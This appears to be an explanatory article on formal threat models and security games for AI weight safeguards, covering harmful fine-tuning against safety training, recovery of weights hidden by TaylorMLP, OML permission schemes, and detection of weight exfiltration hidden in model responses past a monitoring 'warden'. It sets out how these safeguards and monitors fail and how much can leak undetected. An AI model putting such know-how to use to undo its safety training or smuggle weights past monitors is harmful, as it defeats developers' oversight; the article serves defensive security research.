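# Formal threat models for safeguards on AI model weights

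## Background: retraining a released model, and what a security game is

A formal threat model for an AI safeguard specifies who might attack a model, what the attacker has to work with, and what would count as success. Cryptographers have written such threat models for encryption since the 1980s, in a form they call a security game. Security games are newer to AI, where developers claim informally that recovering a model's weights, or retraining the model for harm, would take substantial resources. Judging these claims requires basic knowledge of machine learning and cryptography.

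### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for each input. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it privately and change any number in it. Training is the process that sets these numbers. It starts from a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs lie from the wanted outputs on a set of examples; a loss of zero means a perfect fit. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in steps. At each step a program computes the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

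θ_new = θ − η · (slope of the loss at θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Fine-tuning usually runs the same procedure on new data, starting from an already trained model.

A model with a single weight is enough to show the mechanism. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a proof. The model outputs its weight, θ, whatever the input, and the loss on an example with label y is ½(θ − y)². The slope is θ − y, so a training step with learning rate η moves θ a fraction η of the way towards y. Let the label 1 stand for a harmful behaviour and 0 for a refusal, and suppose that early training left the weight at 1. The developer runs three steps of safety training towards 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, which takes the weight from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25,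 then 0.125. The developer then publishes the model, and an attacker downloads it and uses the same procedure to train it back towards 1.

| Attacker's steps | Weight | Loss on the harmful label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.891 | 0.006 |

If a loss below 0.01 counts as success, the attacker needs three steps. More safety training would hardly have helped. Ten steps of safety training would have pushed the weight to about 0.001, but the loss on the harmful label can only approach 0.5, and each of the attacker's steps divides it by four, so three steps would still be enough. The learning rate matters much more. At a rate of 0.1, the attacker needs 18 steps from the published weight, while at a rate of 1, a single step lands exactly on the harmful label. Above 2, every step overshoots so far that the loss grows.

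The same symmetry holds in large models, though they are far less tidy. Safety training also works by updating the weights, and nothing in the procedure makes the new weights harder to change than the old ones. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes ordinary refusal safeguards as breaking down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) states that a small amount of harmful data can rapidly shift a safety-aligned model. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model against simulated attacks to make its safeguards last longer, and reported resistance over hundreds of steps in tests with up to 26 attacks. But *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) left several newer defences out of its comparisons, partly because the papers that introduced them already contained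 evidence that harmful fine-tuning could defeat them.

### Who moves first

A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and change its safeguards after an attack. A developer who publishes weights can't change the copies others have downloaded, so they have to choose their safeguard before any attack. The attacker can then study the model for as long as they like and choose the training data, the learning rate and every other training setting. In Tamirisa and colleagues' threat model, the defender releases a model with a safeguard, the adversary alters the weights, and safety is measured only afterwards. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* also lets the attacker choose the fine-tuning settings, within a training budget.

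The order changes what a test result is worth. Write T(θ, A) for the number of steps that attack A needs when it starts from the released weights θ. The developer's guarantee is the smallest value of T(θ, A) over all the attacks a claim covers, since the attacker will look for that one. A test with one chosen attack A₀ gives a number at least as large:

T(θ, A₀) ≥ min over A of T(θ, A)

In the one-weight model, a developer who had tested only a learning rate of 0.1 would report a resistance of 18 steps, but an attacker who tried a rate of 1 would need only one step. So the claim has to be that this release withstands every permitted attack. Claiming that each permitted attack has some release that withstands it, possibly a different one each time, is much weaker and isn't enough, because the developer has to pick one release before seeing the attack.

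### The parts of a security game

Cryptographers faced the same order of moves long before anyone published a language model. A designer publishes an encryption scheme, and attackers then study it for decades. Cryptographers responded by defining the contest as a game, though the word has little to do with game theory. Game theory assumes that agents selfishly pursue their own utility, whereas cryptography demands protection against the worst possible behaviour (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025, *Pseudo-Equilibria*). A security game is a probability experiment that ends in a win or a loss. The security claim covers every strategy the rules allow, even pointless ones, so the game doesn't need to specify what the attacker wants.

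The standard example comes from public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. One would like to say that the encrypted text, the ciphertext, reveals nothing about the message. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, turns that wish into a game between the attacker and a challenger, an honest party who runs the scheme:

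1. The challenger generates the two keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin b, which comes up 0 or 1, encrypts the message m_b and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker outputs a guess at b and wins if the guess is right.

Generating the keys is the setup. The attacker sees the public key and one ciphertext, but not the secret key or the coin. The attacker then outputs a single bit and wins if it equals b. Cryptographers call the property indistinguishability, because a secure scheme leaves the attacker unable to tell an encryption of one message from an encryption of the other. (The two messages should have the same length, or the size of the ciphertext could reveal which one was encrypted.) Letting the attacker choose both messages exposes real weaknesses. If a scheme always turned the same message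 into the same ciphertext, the attacker could encrypt m₀ with the public key, compare the result with the ciphertext, and win every time. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, gives a practical example of such a scheme, in which anybody could encrypt each candidate's name and match the results against the voters' ballots.

The rules also have to specify what the attacker may ask. Cryptographers model permitted questions with an oracle, a black box that answers one kind of query. In the version of the encryption game in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026), the attacker may submit many pairs of messages, and one hidden coin flip determines whether the challenger encrypts the first message of every pair or the second. A stronger version adds an oracle that decrypts any ciphertext except those the challenger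 produced from the attacker's pairs, since decrypting one of those would reveal the coin flip. Whether a scheme counts as secure can depend on which oracles the attacker has. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) analysed three ways of encrypting long messages with a block cipher, a keyed function that scrambles one short block of data at a time. All three are secure in the first kind of game if the cipher is good, but simple attacks break them once the attacker may also ask for decryptions.

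An attacker who ignores the ciphertext and tosses a coin, or always answers 0, wins the encryption game half the time. If the ciphertext carries no information about b, every strategy wins with probability exactly one half, so a 50 per cent success rate means the attack has failed completely. Attackers are therefore scored by their advantage, the distance from that baseline, which Shoup defines as |Pr[win] − ½|. The definition uses the absolute value because an attacker who wins only 10 per cent of the time has also learned something, and could win 90 per cent of the time by reversing each answer.

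Papers scale the attacker's advantage differently. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the encryption game to model weights, doubles the distance between the probability of winning and one half, so that advantage runs from 0 to 1. An attacker who wins 60 per cent of the time thus has an advantage of 0.1 by Shoup's definition and 0.2 by this one, so readers comparing papers have to check which definition each uses. The baseline also varies between games. If winning means producing a long secret, the baseline is practically zero because blind guessing almost never succeeds. *Computation on Encrypted Data using Data Flow Authentication* (2017) gives a general definition of advantage as the probability of winning minus the probability of winning trivially, for instance by a blind guess.

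### Hardness and reductions

An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible secret key, so no practical public-key scheme keeps the attacker's advantage at exactly zero. Cryptographers therefore limit the attacker and accept a tiny chance of success, and they use five terms to state both conditions precisely.

The security parameter is a whole number, usually the length of the key in bits, that sets the strength of the scheme. *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* (Rosulek, 2021) compares it to a knob that the user can turn to any level of security.

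An attacker is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the security parameter, such as the cube of that parameter. The attacker may make random choices. An attacker that tries all 2ⁿ keys of length n is not efficient.

A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the security parameter n as n grows, as 2⁻ⁿ does. If an attack has a negligible chance of success, an efficient attacker who repeats it as often as time permits therefore still has a negligible chance overall.

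A hardness assumption is the claim that no efficient algorithm solves a particular problem with more than negligible probability. Nobody has proved the usual ones, but researchers trust them because long efforts to refute them have failed.

A reduction is a proof that any successful attacker on a scheme could be used to solve a problem assumed to be hard. If that assumption is correct, no such attacker exists.

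Shoup's security proof for ElGamal encryption is an example of a reduction. ElGamal uses a kind of arithmetic in which raising a fixed number g to a power is easy but recovering the exponent seems hard. The secret key is a random exponent x, and the public key is gˣ. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a fresh random exponent y and sends two numbers, gʸ and gˣʸ · m. The factor gˣʸ masks the message, and the holder of x can compute it from gʸ and divide it out. The decisional Diffie–Hellman hardness assumption is that nobody who sees gˣ and gʸ can efficiently tell gˣʸ from gᶻ, where z is a random exponent independent of x and y.

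Suppose an attacker wins the encryption game 60 per cent of the time. The solver receives gˣ, gʸ and a third number that is either gˣʸ or gᶻ, and has to say which. It plays the challenger by giving the attacker gˣ as the public key, accepting two messages, picking one at random, masking it with the third number and passing on the result. If the third number is gˣʸ, this is the real game, and the attacker guesses correctly 60 per cent of the time. If it is gᶻ, the mask is uniformly random and hides the message completely, so the attacker is right half the time. The solver answers "gˣʸ" whenever the attacker guesses correctly, so it gives that answer 60 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. This gap of 0.1 contradicts the assumption that the problem is hard. The attacker's advantage against ElGamal equals the solver's advantage against the hard problem.

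A reduction proves a scheme secure only on the assumption that an underlying problem is hard, and that assumption can still be doubted. Keeler and Smyth work through ElGamal with toy numbers, using arithmetic modulo 23, a g of 5, a secret key of 6 and a public key of 8. Anyone can find that secret key by trying at most 22 exponents. At realistic sizes the search is infeasible for ordinary computers, but Shor's algorithm would solve the underlying problem quickly on a large quantum computer. ElGamal would then be broken, even though Shoup's argument would still be correct. For model weights, doubt about the assumptions starts earlier, because an attacker who can train the model has options that an attacker on encryption lacks.

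### Two ways to state a bound

The definitions of "efficient" and "negligible" both describe what happens as the security parameter grows without limit. This asymptotic approach classifies a scheme only as secure or not secure, and deliberately leaves out concrete quantities. An attack whose running time grows as the hundredth power of the key length counts as efficient, and a scheme can meet the definition of security and still be easy to break at the key length people use. *Provable Security & Computational Cryptography* (Kobeissi, 2025) compares two versions of the encryption standard AES. The best known attack takes about 2¹²⁶ operations against the version with 128-bit keys and about 2²⁵⁴ against the one with 256-bit keys, but the asymptotic approach classifies both as secure.

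Concrete security uses explicit numbers to limit an adversary's chance of success. Lecture slides from Purdue University give the usual definition, in which a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if every adversary who runs for time at most t succeeds with probability at most ε. In Kobeissi's example, any attack using at most 2⁸⁰ units of effort succeeds with probability no better than 2⁻⁶⁴. The user decides whether that is good enough, which depends on who is attacking. According to the Purdue slides, 2⁶⁰ processor cycles take nine years on one 4 GHz processor, or less than a minute on the fastest supercomputer. Kobeissi estimates that, at the cheapest cloud rates, 2⁶⁵ cycles cost about $130,000 and 2⁷⁵ cost about $130 million. These times and prices go out of date as hardware improves.

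Bellare and colleagues, who brought this approach to symmetric encryption, counted the attacker's running time, number of queries and amount of ciphertext seen as separate resources. Earlier work had measured only running time, because an attacker cannot make more queries than there is time for. They objected that collecting genuine pairs of messages and ciphertexts is usually harder than running computations on one's own machine. Their bound for CBC, the most popular of the three methods they studied, shows why the distinction is useful. Even with a perfect block cipher, the bound on the attacker's advantage grows roughly as the square of the number of blocks seen, divided by 2⁶⁴ for a cipher with 64-bit blocks. After about four billion blocks, or about 34 gigabytes, the bound no longer guarantees any security, however little computing the attacker has done.

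Reductions also weaken the concrete security guarantee. If a solver has to run the attacker 1,024 times, and the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the proof rules out only attackers who need fewer than about 2⁷⁰ steps. An asymptotic theorem does not show this loss.

The concrete form suits model weights better. A released model is a single file of fixed size, so there is no sequence of ever larger versions whose safety could approach perfection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in schemes for releasing weights, the security parameter is often fixed and implicit, set by something like the size of the model. A developer can still state a budget and a probability, and anyone testing the claim then knows what would refute it.

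### Secrecy and resistance

Claims about weights come in two kinds. In the first, the developer publishes an altered form of the model that users can run, and claims that nobody can recover the original weights from it. This resembles encryption, so Yang and colleagues could adapt the security games used for encryption fairly directly.

The other concerns weights the attacker already has, and the claim is that they resist harmful retraining. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls this resistance and defines it as the degree to which a defence can prevent training towards harmful ends; the common name is now tamper resistance. The defence has no key or other secret to rely on. A developer can hope to show that a successful attack takes a great deal of data and computing, but not that it is impossible, because anyone with enough of both could train an unprotected model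 from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers with that kind of budget for this reason.

Neither property implies the other. A fully open model might still be slow to retrain, and a release that perfectly hides its original weights might be easy to fine-tune in its altered form.

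## Writing the game when the weights must stay secret

A company that serves its model over the internet keeps the weights, but its users have to send it their data. Publishing the weights removes that need, but the company loses control over the model. Weight release schemes are meant to avoid both problems by publishing an altered model and hiding the original weights. In June 2025, Yang and colleagues defined the parts of such a scheme and formalized three ways of breaking one as games.

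### Five algorithms and a correctness test

In their definition, a weight release scheme has five parts:

- Train takes a dataset D and produces the original weights W.
- Run takes W and an input x and produces the model's output y.
- KGen generates a secret key for the developer and a public key for users. Many schemes need no keys, and then this step does nothing.
- Release takes the secret key and W and produces the released weights W′.
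- Run′ takes the public key, W′ and x and produces an output. This is the program that users run at home.

Any of these may involve chance. Training twice on the same data gives two different sets of weights, and even one model's outputs can vary slightly from run to run. The games therefore use a test, Same(a, b), which two objects pass if the distance between them is below a chosen threshold, and never require exact equality. For weights, Yang and colleagues suggest using a matrix norm of the difference as the distance, with a threshold of 10⁻³ for some kinds of model.

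The correctness game has no attacker:

1. KGen generates the two keys.
2. Train produces W from D.
3. Release turns W into W′.
4. The challenger picks a random input x.
5. Run computes y from W and x.
6. Run′ computes y′ from W′ and x.
7. The game outputs 1 if y′ and y pass the Same test.

A scheme is correct if the game always outputs 1, which means users get the answers the original model would have given. Without this requirement, a developer could publish random numbers and hide W perfectly.

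A toy scheme helps in checking the definitions. The model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a · b · x. The original weights are 2 and 3. Release publishes only their product, 6, and Run′ multiplies the input by 6. The scheme is correct, and nobody can tell from the 6 whether the original weights were 2 and 3 or 1 and 6.

### Recovering the weights

The most obvious way to break a scheme is to undo it:

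1. Train produces W from D.
2. KGen generates the keys.
3. Release turns W into W′.
4. The attacker receives the public key and W′, and outputs a guess W*.
5. The attacker wins if W* and W pass the Same test.

The baseline is practically zero, so the advantage is the probability of winning. An attacker who wins has the developer's original model and can run it at full speed, fine-tune it with ordinary tools or sell copies.

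Yang and colleagues regard security in this game as weak protection, useful mainly for proving that a scheme is broken. In the toy scheme, for example, an attacker who sees 6 has infinitely many pairs to choose from and will almost certainly lose, but any of those pairs works as well as the original. The same problem arises in large networks. Choi points out in *Secret Coordinates*, an MIT project report, that reordering a network's hidden units, along with the weights going in and out of them, doesn't change any output. An attacker who recovers a reordered copy may therefore fail the Same test even though the copy works as well as the original.

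The threshold can also make winning too easy. If the developer lightly fine-tuned a public model, the public model's weights may already lie within the threshold, and an attacker could win by submitting a file that anyone can download. Whoever sets the threshold has to check it against such guesses first.

### Getting answers too cheaply

Some schemes slow the released model down on purpose, so that it is good enough for trying out but too slow for large-scale use. The attacker may then care less about the weights than about speed:

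1. Train produces W from D.
2. KGen generates the keys.
3. Release turns W into W′.
4. The challenger picks a random input x.
5. Run′ computes the slow answer y′ from W′ and x.
6. The attacker receives the public key, W′ and x, and outputs an answer y*.
7. The attacker wins if y* and y′ pass the Same test.

Anyone can win the game as it stands by running Run′. The usual restriction to polynomial-time attackers doesn't prevent this, because Run′ itself runs in polynomial time. Yang and colleagues point out that such an attacker could also distil the released model, meaning train a faster model to imitate its outputs. They therefore require the attacker to use less computation than running Run′ on x. A win then means getting the answer with less computation than the developer intended. For example, rounding the released weights to fewer digits counts as an attack if it speeds the model up without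 changing the answers.

The limit rules out distillation rather artificially, because the attacker receives W′ and x together and must fit all their work into the budget for a single answer. Outside the game, an attacker could spend a month distilling the model and then answer millions of questions with little work per question. A more realistic game would give the attacker W′ first, allow a separate and much larger budget for preparation, and then draw x.

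### Telling two originals apart

The last game adapts the encryption game from the previous section, with two sets of weights in place of the two messages:

1. The challenger tosses a fair coin b.
2. KGen generates the keys.
3. Train produces W₀ from D.
4. Train runs again on D and produces W₁, which must fail the Same test against W₀.
5. Release turns W_b into W′.
6. The attacker receives the public key, W₀, W₁ and W′, and outputs a guess b′.
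7. The attacker wins if b′ = b.

The attacker's advantage is twice the distance between its probability of winning and one half. If an attacker wins reliably, the release leaks some information about the weights, though perhaps not enough to reconstruct them.

Copying the encryption game creates a problem, though, because W′ has to work, whereas a ciphertext is useless without the key. The attacker can look for an input on which W₀ and W₁ give clearly different answers, run W′ on it, and check which answer it gives. In the toy scheme, if the candidates are the pairs 2, 3 and 2, 4, the released model multiplies by either 6 or 8, so a single run shows which pair was used. Two training runs of a large model almost always disagree on some input, so practically no correct scheme can pass this game unless the resource limit prevents the attacker from even running the released model.

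The fix is to require both candidates to compute the same function, as cryptographers do when defining program obfuscation. If the candidates are (2, 3) and (1, 6), the toy release is perfectly secure because both give the number 6.

### Two reductions

Yang and colleagues argue that security in either of the other two games implies security against weight recovery. For each game, they give a reduction that turns an attacker who recovers weights into one who wins that game.

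For efficient inference, B gives W′ to A, receives the recovered weights, and runs them on x with the fast original program, Run. If A has recovered W, correctness ensures that the fast answer matches the slow one, so B wins whenever A does. This requires the small extra assumption that weights close enough to pass the Same test also give outputs close enough to pass it. B must also stay within budget, so the reduction assumes that recovering the weights and running them once takes far less computation than one run of Run′.

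For indistinguishability, B again gives W′ to A, then answers 0 if the recovered weights match W₀ and 1 otherwise. Yang and colleagues reason that B wins whenever A does, so B's advantage is at least as large as A's. But advantage also depends on what happens when A fails. Let p be the probability that A recovers the right weights, and q the probability that it outputs the other candidate.

- If b = 0, B wins when A's output matches W₀, which happens with probability p.
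- If b = 1, B wins unless A's output matches W₀, which is now the wrong candidate. B therefore wins with probability 1 − q.

The coin is fair, so

Pr[B wins] = ½ · p + ½ · (1 − q)

advantage of B = 2 · |½(p + 1 − q) − ½| = |p − q|

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, B wins 75 per cent of the time and has an advantage of 0.5, not the 0.6 given by the published inequality. The inequality holds in general only if q is zero. The q term corrects for cases where A "recovers" the weights without learning anything from W′. In an extreme case, training always ends in one of two solutions, equally often, and A ignores W′ and always submits the same one. Both p and q are then one half, so B's advantage is zero, which is correct because A has learned nothing.

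For a network with billions of weights, q is tiny because A would have to match by chance the result of a training run it never saw, so the implication still holds in practice. In the repaired game, where both candidates compute the same function, q can be large, and p − q measures whether the release points to the original weights more than to an equally good substitute.

### TaylorMLP

Yang and colleagues applied their definitions to TaylorMLP, a scheme for large language models proposed in *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024). These models alternate between two kinds of layer, one of which is the MLP layer. An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix V, adds a list of numbers b, applies a fixed function called the activation function to each result, and combines the results using a second matrix W and a second list c. TaylorMLP hides b, W and c in each MLP layer.

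In their place, the developer publishes the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a chosen point by a sum of powers. The coefficients come from the curve's height, slope, curvature and higher derivatives at that point. For each hidden weight w in the matrix W, the developer publishes N + 1 coefficients:

Θₙ = w · Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!   for n = 0, 1, …, N

Here Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative of the activation function, and z₀ is the chosen point, which the developer publishes along with V. The coefficient for n = 0 also has c added to it. Using more terms improves the approximation but slows the model. On Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues measured 0.031 seconds per token for the original model, 0.134 seconds with N = 4, and 0.324 seconds with N = 8. Four was enough to preserve accuracy. They present the delay as a benefit because it discourages large-scale unauthorised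 use.

They also say that recovering the weights is infeasible. To test this, they replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and tried to learn them again. Training Mistral-7B on question-answering datasets left it with an average accuracy of 0.078, against 0.461 for the original. Training Llama-3-8B to imitate the original's outputs also failed badly. But neither test uses the published coefficients, which contain the information about the weights.

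A simplified case shows how much the coefficients reveal. Suppose that the activation function squares its input, the hidden weight is 3, and z₀ + b is 2. The square function has slope 4 at that point and a second derivative of 2, so the coefficients for n = 1 and n = 2 are 3 · 4 = 12 and 3 · 2 / 2 = 3. The second coefficient is the hidden weight, and the first then gives z₀ + b. Real activation functions have more complicated derivatives, but the coefficients still depend on just two unknowns, the weight and z₀ + b, and thousands of weights share the same z₀ + b. Each term that the developer adds to slow users down adds another equation in these unknowns, so N = 8 gives eight equations. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels the weight and leaves an equation in z₀ + b alone.

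Yang and colleagues solved these equations for six models on a machine with 20 processor cores and no graphics card. They counted a weight as recovered if their estimate was within 1 per cent of the true value.

| Model | Protected parameters | Recovered | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 28 million | 99.99% | 20 s | $0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B | 403 million | 99.76% | 117 s | $0.05 |
| OPT-2.7B | 839 million | 99.82% | 188 s | $0.07 |
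| OPT-6.7B | 2.1 billion | 99.88% | 418 s | $0.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.4 billion | 100.00% | 319 s | $0.13 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.8 billion | 100.00% | 571 s | $0.22 |

Rounding errors prevented the recovery of the remaining weights. Strictly speaking, the table doesn't show wins in the weight-recovery game, which compares all the weights at once against a single threshold. On OPT-1.3B, about a million weights missed the 1 per cent mark, and Yang and colleagues don't report how well the recovered models answer questions. Still, the Llama-2 results leave little doubt that the scheme fails at its main purpose.

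Yang and colleagues infer from their reductions that TaylorMLP also fails the other two games. For the efficient inference game, that doesn't quite follow, because the reduction requires recovery to take much less time than one slow answer. Recovering Llama-2-7B took 319 seconds. At the speeds measured on Llama-3-8B with N = 8, an attacker with the original weights saves about 0.29 seconds per token, so the savings would match the recovery time after roughly 1,100 tokens, or a page or two of text. This is only a rough estimate, because the two papers used different models and machines. A short answer wouldn't satisfy the reduction's condition, but an attacker needs to recover the weights only once. The problem is the game's single-answer budget, and with a separate preparation phase, TaylorMLP would fail the game, as it should.

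### What secrecy leaves out

The largest gap is harmful fine-tuning, which an attacker can apply to W′ without looking for W. In the toy scheme, for example, anyone can change the published 6 to −6. Yang and colleagues list preventing abuse and unwanted modification as possible goals of a scheme, but the attacker never trains anything towards a new behaviour in their games, and no winning condition measures harm.

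TaylorMLP shows that the gap occurs in practice. Wang and colleagues argue that the scheme blocks LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training small additions to existing weights, because LoRA needs the original weights. But on Llama-3-8B, they protected 1.3 billion of about 8 billion parameters. The matrix V and the attention layers, which are the other main part of the model, stay public. Their experiments tested only whether someone could relearn the protected part from scratch, so they don't show that the rest resists fine-tuning.

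In Choi's "edit-forgery" game, the developer uses a secret key to rewrite the weights without changing any output, then publishes the result. The attacker wins by finding a change to the published weights that stays within a budget and scores above a threshold on a given task, without having to recover the original weights. For a simple two-layer model, Choi proves that the rewriting obstructs edits that adjust hidden features one at a time. With d features, an attacker who makes that kind of edit without the key achieves on average only 2/(d + 2) of the intended change, leaving aside any uniform rescaling, or about 0.2 per cent for 1,000 features. Choi acknowledges that full fine-tuning and sufficiently flexible LoRA updates get around this obstacle, so the result covers a narrow family of attacks.

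### Permission for each use

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes another scheme for controlled release, in which users download the model but need the owner's permission for each input. To run the model on an input x, a user sends the owner a short code derived from x and receives a permission token that works only for x. The model answers normally with a valid token and poorly without one.

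Two games define what security would mean. Both give the attacker the whole released model and up to N authorised answers. In the extraction game, the attacker then submits a model of their own that needs no tokens, the challenger draws a new input, and the attacker wins if the two models' answers to it are close enough. In the forgery game, the attacker sees a new input and has to produce a token that makes the released model answer it well. The extraction game avoids two of the problems above, since it compares answers instead of weights and lets the attacker prepare before the new input arrives. It still doesn't cover harmful fine-tuning, because an attacker who turns the model into one that gives different answers loses the game.

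An attacker who holds the code can delete a check that sits in front of the model, so the check has to be built into the model's computation in such a way that removing it ruins the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible in principle if a strong form of program obfuscation exists, and they also consider encrypted computation and trusted hardware. They also prove that no design can protect a model that gives unlimited authorised answers, because the answers alone eventually suffice to train a copy. Their estimate of how many answers the owner can safely give may well be too high, because it comes from a theorem about how many examples are always enough to copy a model, and an attacker may manage with fewer.

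OML 1.0, the version that was built, detects violations after they happen. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions, then puts those questions to public services that may be running it without permission. If a service skips authorisation for 5 per cent of its queries, the owner can catch it using 100 such questions with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter model could hold around 1,000 of these question-and-response pairs, called fingerprints, with little loss of accuracy. This can deter a company with public customers and a deposit to lose, but not someone who runs the model privately, because they will never receive the secret questions.

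### Weights kept on a server

A developer can avoid all these difficulties by not releasing the weights, or by releasing only some of them, as in *SLIP-SEC* (2025), a Microsoft framework for splitting a model's computation between a trusted and an untrusted machine. The weights then still have to be safe from thieves. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who has taken over the server that runs the model. That server has to send text to customers, and the attacker could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking responses for an accomplice to collect. Their game has six steps, slightly simplified here:

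1. The attacker prepares a plan for both halves of the attack, the one on the server and the one outside.
2. The challenger draws n random bits, which stand for the weights, and a random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in the model's choice of words.
3. The half on the server receives the bits and the seed, and writes a response of at most ℓ tokens.
4. A checking program, called the warden, examines the response and the seed. If it flags the response, the attacker loses.
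5. The half outside reads the response and outputs n bits.
6. The attacker wins if these are the original bits.

The accomplice outside also knows the seed in one version of the game, but not in a more restricted version. The baseline is 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of guessing all n bits. A warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest responses with probability at most α and no attacker beats the baseline by more than ε. The first condition is essential because a warden that flagged every response would stop all leaks but also make the service unusable for customers.

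The defence relies on text generation being nearly repeatable once the seed is fixed. A separate, trusted server can rerun a random sample of the logged responses with the same model and seed, and it will get the same token almost every time, with exceptions caused by tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The warden measures how surprising each sampled response is given the rerun and flags it if the surprise exceeds τ bits per token.

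Every response that passes has a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ). Probabilities add up to one, so at most 2^(ℓτ) different responses can pass, and each can leak at most ℓτ bits. If τ were 0.1, a 500-token response could leak up to 50 bits, and an attacker who tried to send 60 would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. This limit holds for any encoding and any amount of computing power.

The same theorem gives no useful limit on false alarms. Its bound on α drops below one only when τ is larger than the number of bits needed to specify any token in the vocabulary, about 17 for a vocabulary of 130,000. With τ that large, the leakage bound would allow every possible response to pass. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured.

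Rinberg and colleagues also prove tighter limits for accomplices who don't know the seed. In their experiments, only about 2 per cent of positions left more than one acceptable token. If each of these positions has two acceptable tokens, the attacker controls about 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token response. This assumes that such positions occur independently of one another, but a determined attacker might be able to make them depend on each other. Another theorem, meant to tighten this limit, appears to contain an error. With the same figures, its printed formula gives a higher limit of 0.86 bits per token. The formula treats a token outside the attacker's control as always wrong, although with two candidates it would be right by chance half the time. Correcting for this gives about 0.0003 bits per token.

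Developers need to know how long a theft would take. Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte of text a day. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would need about a day. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the tokens that the warden would accept could carry less than 0.5 per cent of the information, so the theft would take more than 200 days. By then the security team may have noticed, or the model may be out of date. But the estimate is proportional to n, so an attacker satisfied with a compressed copy a quarter of the size could finish in about 50 days.

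The guarantee also assumes that the trusted server and the logs are intact, that the attacker cannot predict which responses the server will check, and that text responses are the only way out of the machine. The method detects leaks but does not stop them, so the developer still has to decide whether to respond to an alarm by investigating more closely, limiting traffic, or generating a fresh response before anything leaves the building.

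False alarms turned out to be a practical problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 10⁻² in one place and as 10⁻² per cent in another, a hundredfold difference, and they leave open how to combine evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. It raised a false alarm in at least 98 per cent of honest streams of 250 responses. Their monitor accumulates evidence over whole responses and keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, however long it runs, provided that future traffic resembles the traffic used to calibrate it. It raised no false alarms in their tests on four models, but it missed some leaks of up to a few hundredths of a bit per token. At that rate, leaking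 a terabyte of weights would take hundreds of trillions of tokens, but leaking a 128-bit cryptographic key would take a few thousand.

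## Writing the game for resistance to harmful fine-tuning

In a game for tamper resistance, the attacker starts with the released weights, may change any of them, and wins by turning the model into a harmful one. The moves are easy to define, but the winning condition is harder because no program can decide whether a model is harmful, and the attacker might have been able to do the same harm with another model.

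### Four conditions for an immunized model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* begins with a score H for the harmfulness of a model's outputs, for instance from a toxicity classifier, and a threshold φ, the highest score the defender will accept. A second score, C, measures capability on harmless tasks. Let M be the original model, M* the defended one, and M*ₜ the defended one after t steps of harmful training. A successful defence then has to meet four conditions:

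- Resistance keeps harm below the threshold. In the strong form, H(M*ₜ) ≤ φ for every t, however long the attacker trains. In the weak form, passing φ takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
- Stability means that the defence leaves ordinary performance about the same, so C(M*) ≈ C(M) before any attack.
- Generalization means resistance to harmful data that the defender didn't use in building the defence. The new data may come from the same domain or from a different one.
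- Trainability means that harmless fine-tuning works about as well on M* as on M, and in about as many steps.

A defence does not have to keep the model trainable, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is also safe from harmful fine-tuning. But people who want to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes would then have a reason to break the defence.

Strong resistance is out of reach against an attacker who can train a model from scratch, so the weak form matters more in practice. Its printed formula is max over t of H(M*ₜ) ≤ φ. Read literally, that is the strong form again, because if the highest score over all steps stays below φ, every score does. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, and Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, express it better:

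choose θ to maximise T(θ), where T(θ) = the smallest t with H(M*ₜ) > φ

In words, the defender wants the fastest successful attack to be as slow as possible. (The two papers use the letters f and g for harm and capability in opposite ways, which H and C avoid.)

Both papers assume that the model starts below φ, which isn't always true. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues tried requests for malicious code as a test, but the original models had no safeguard against them.

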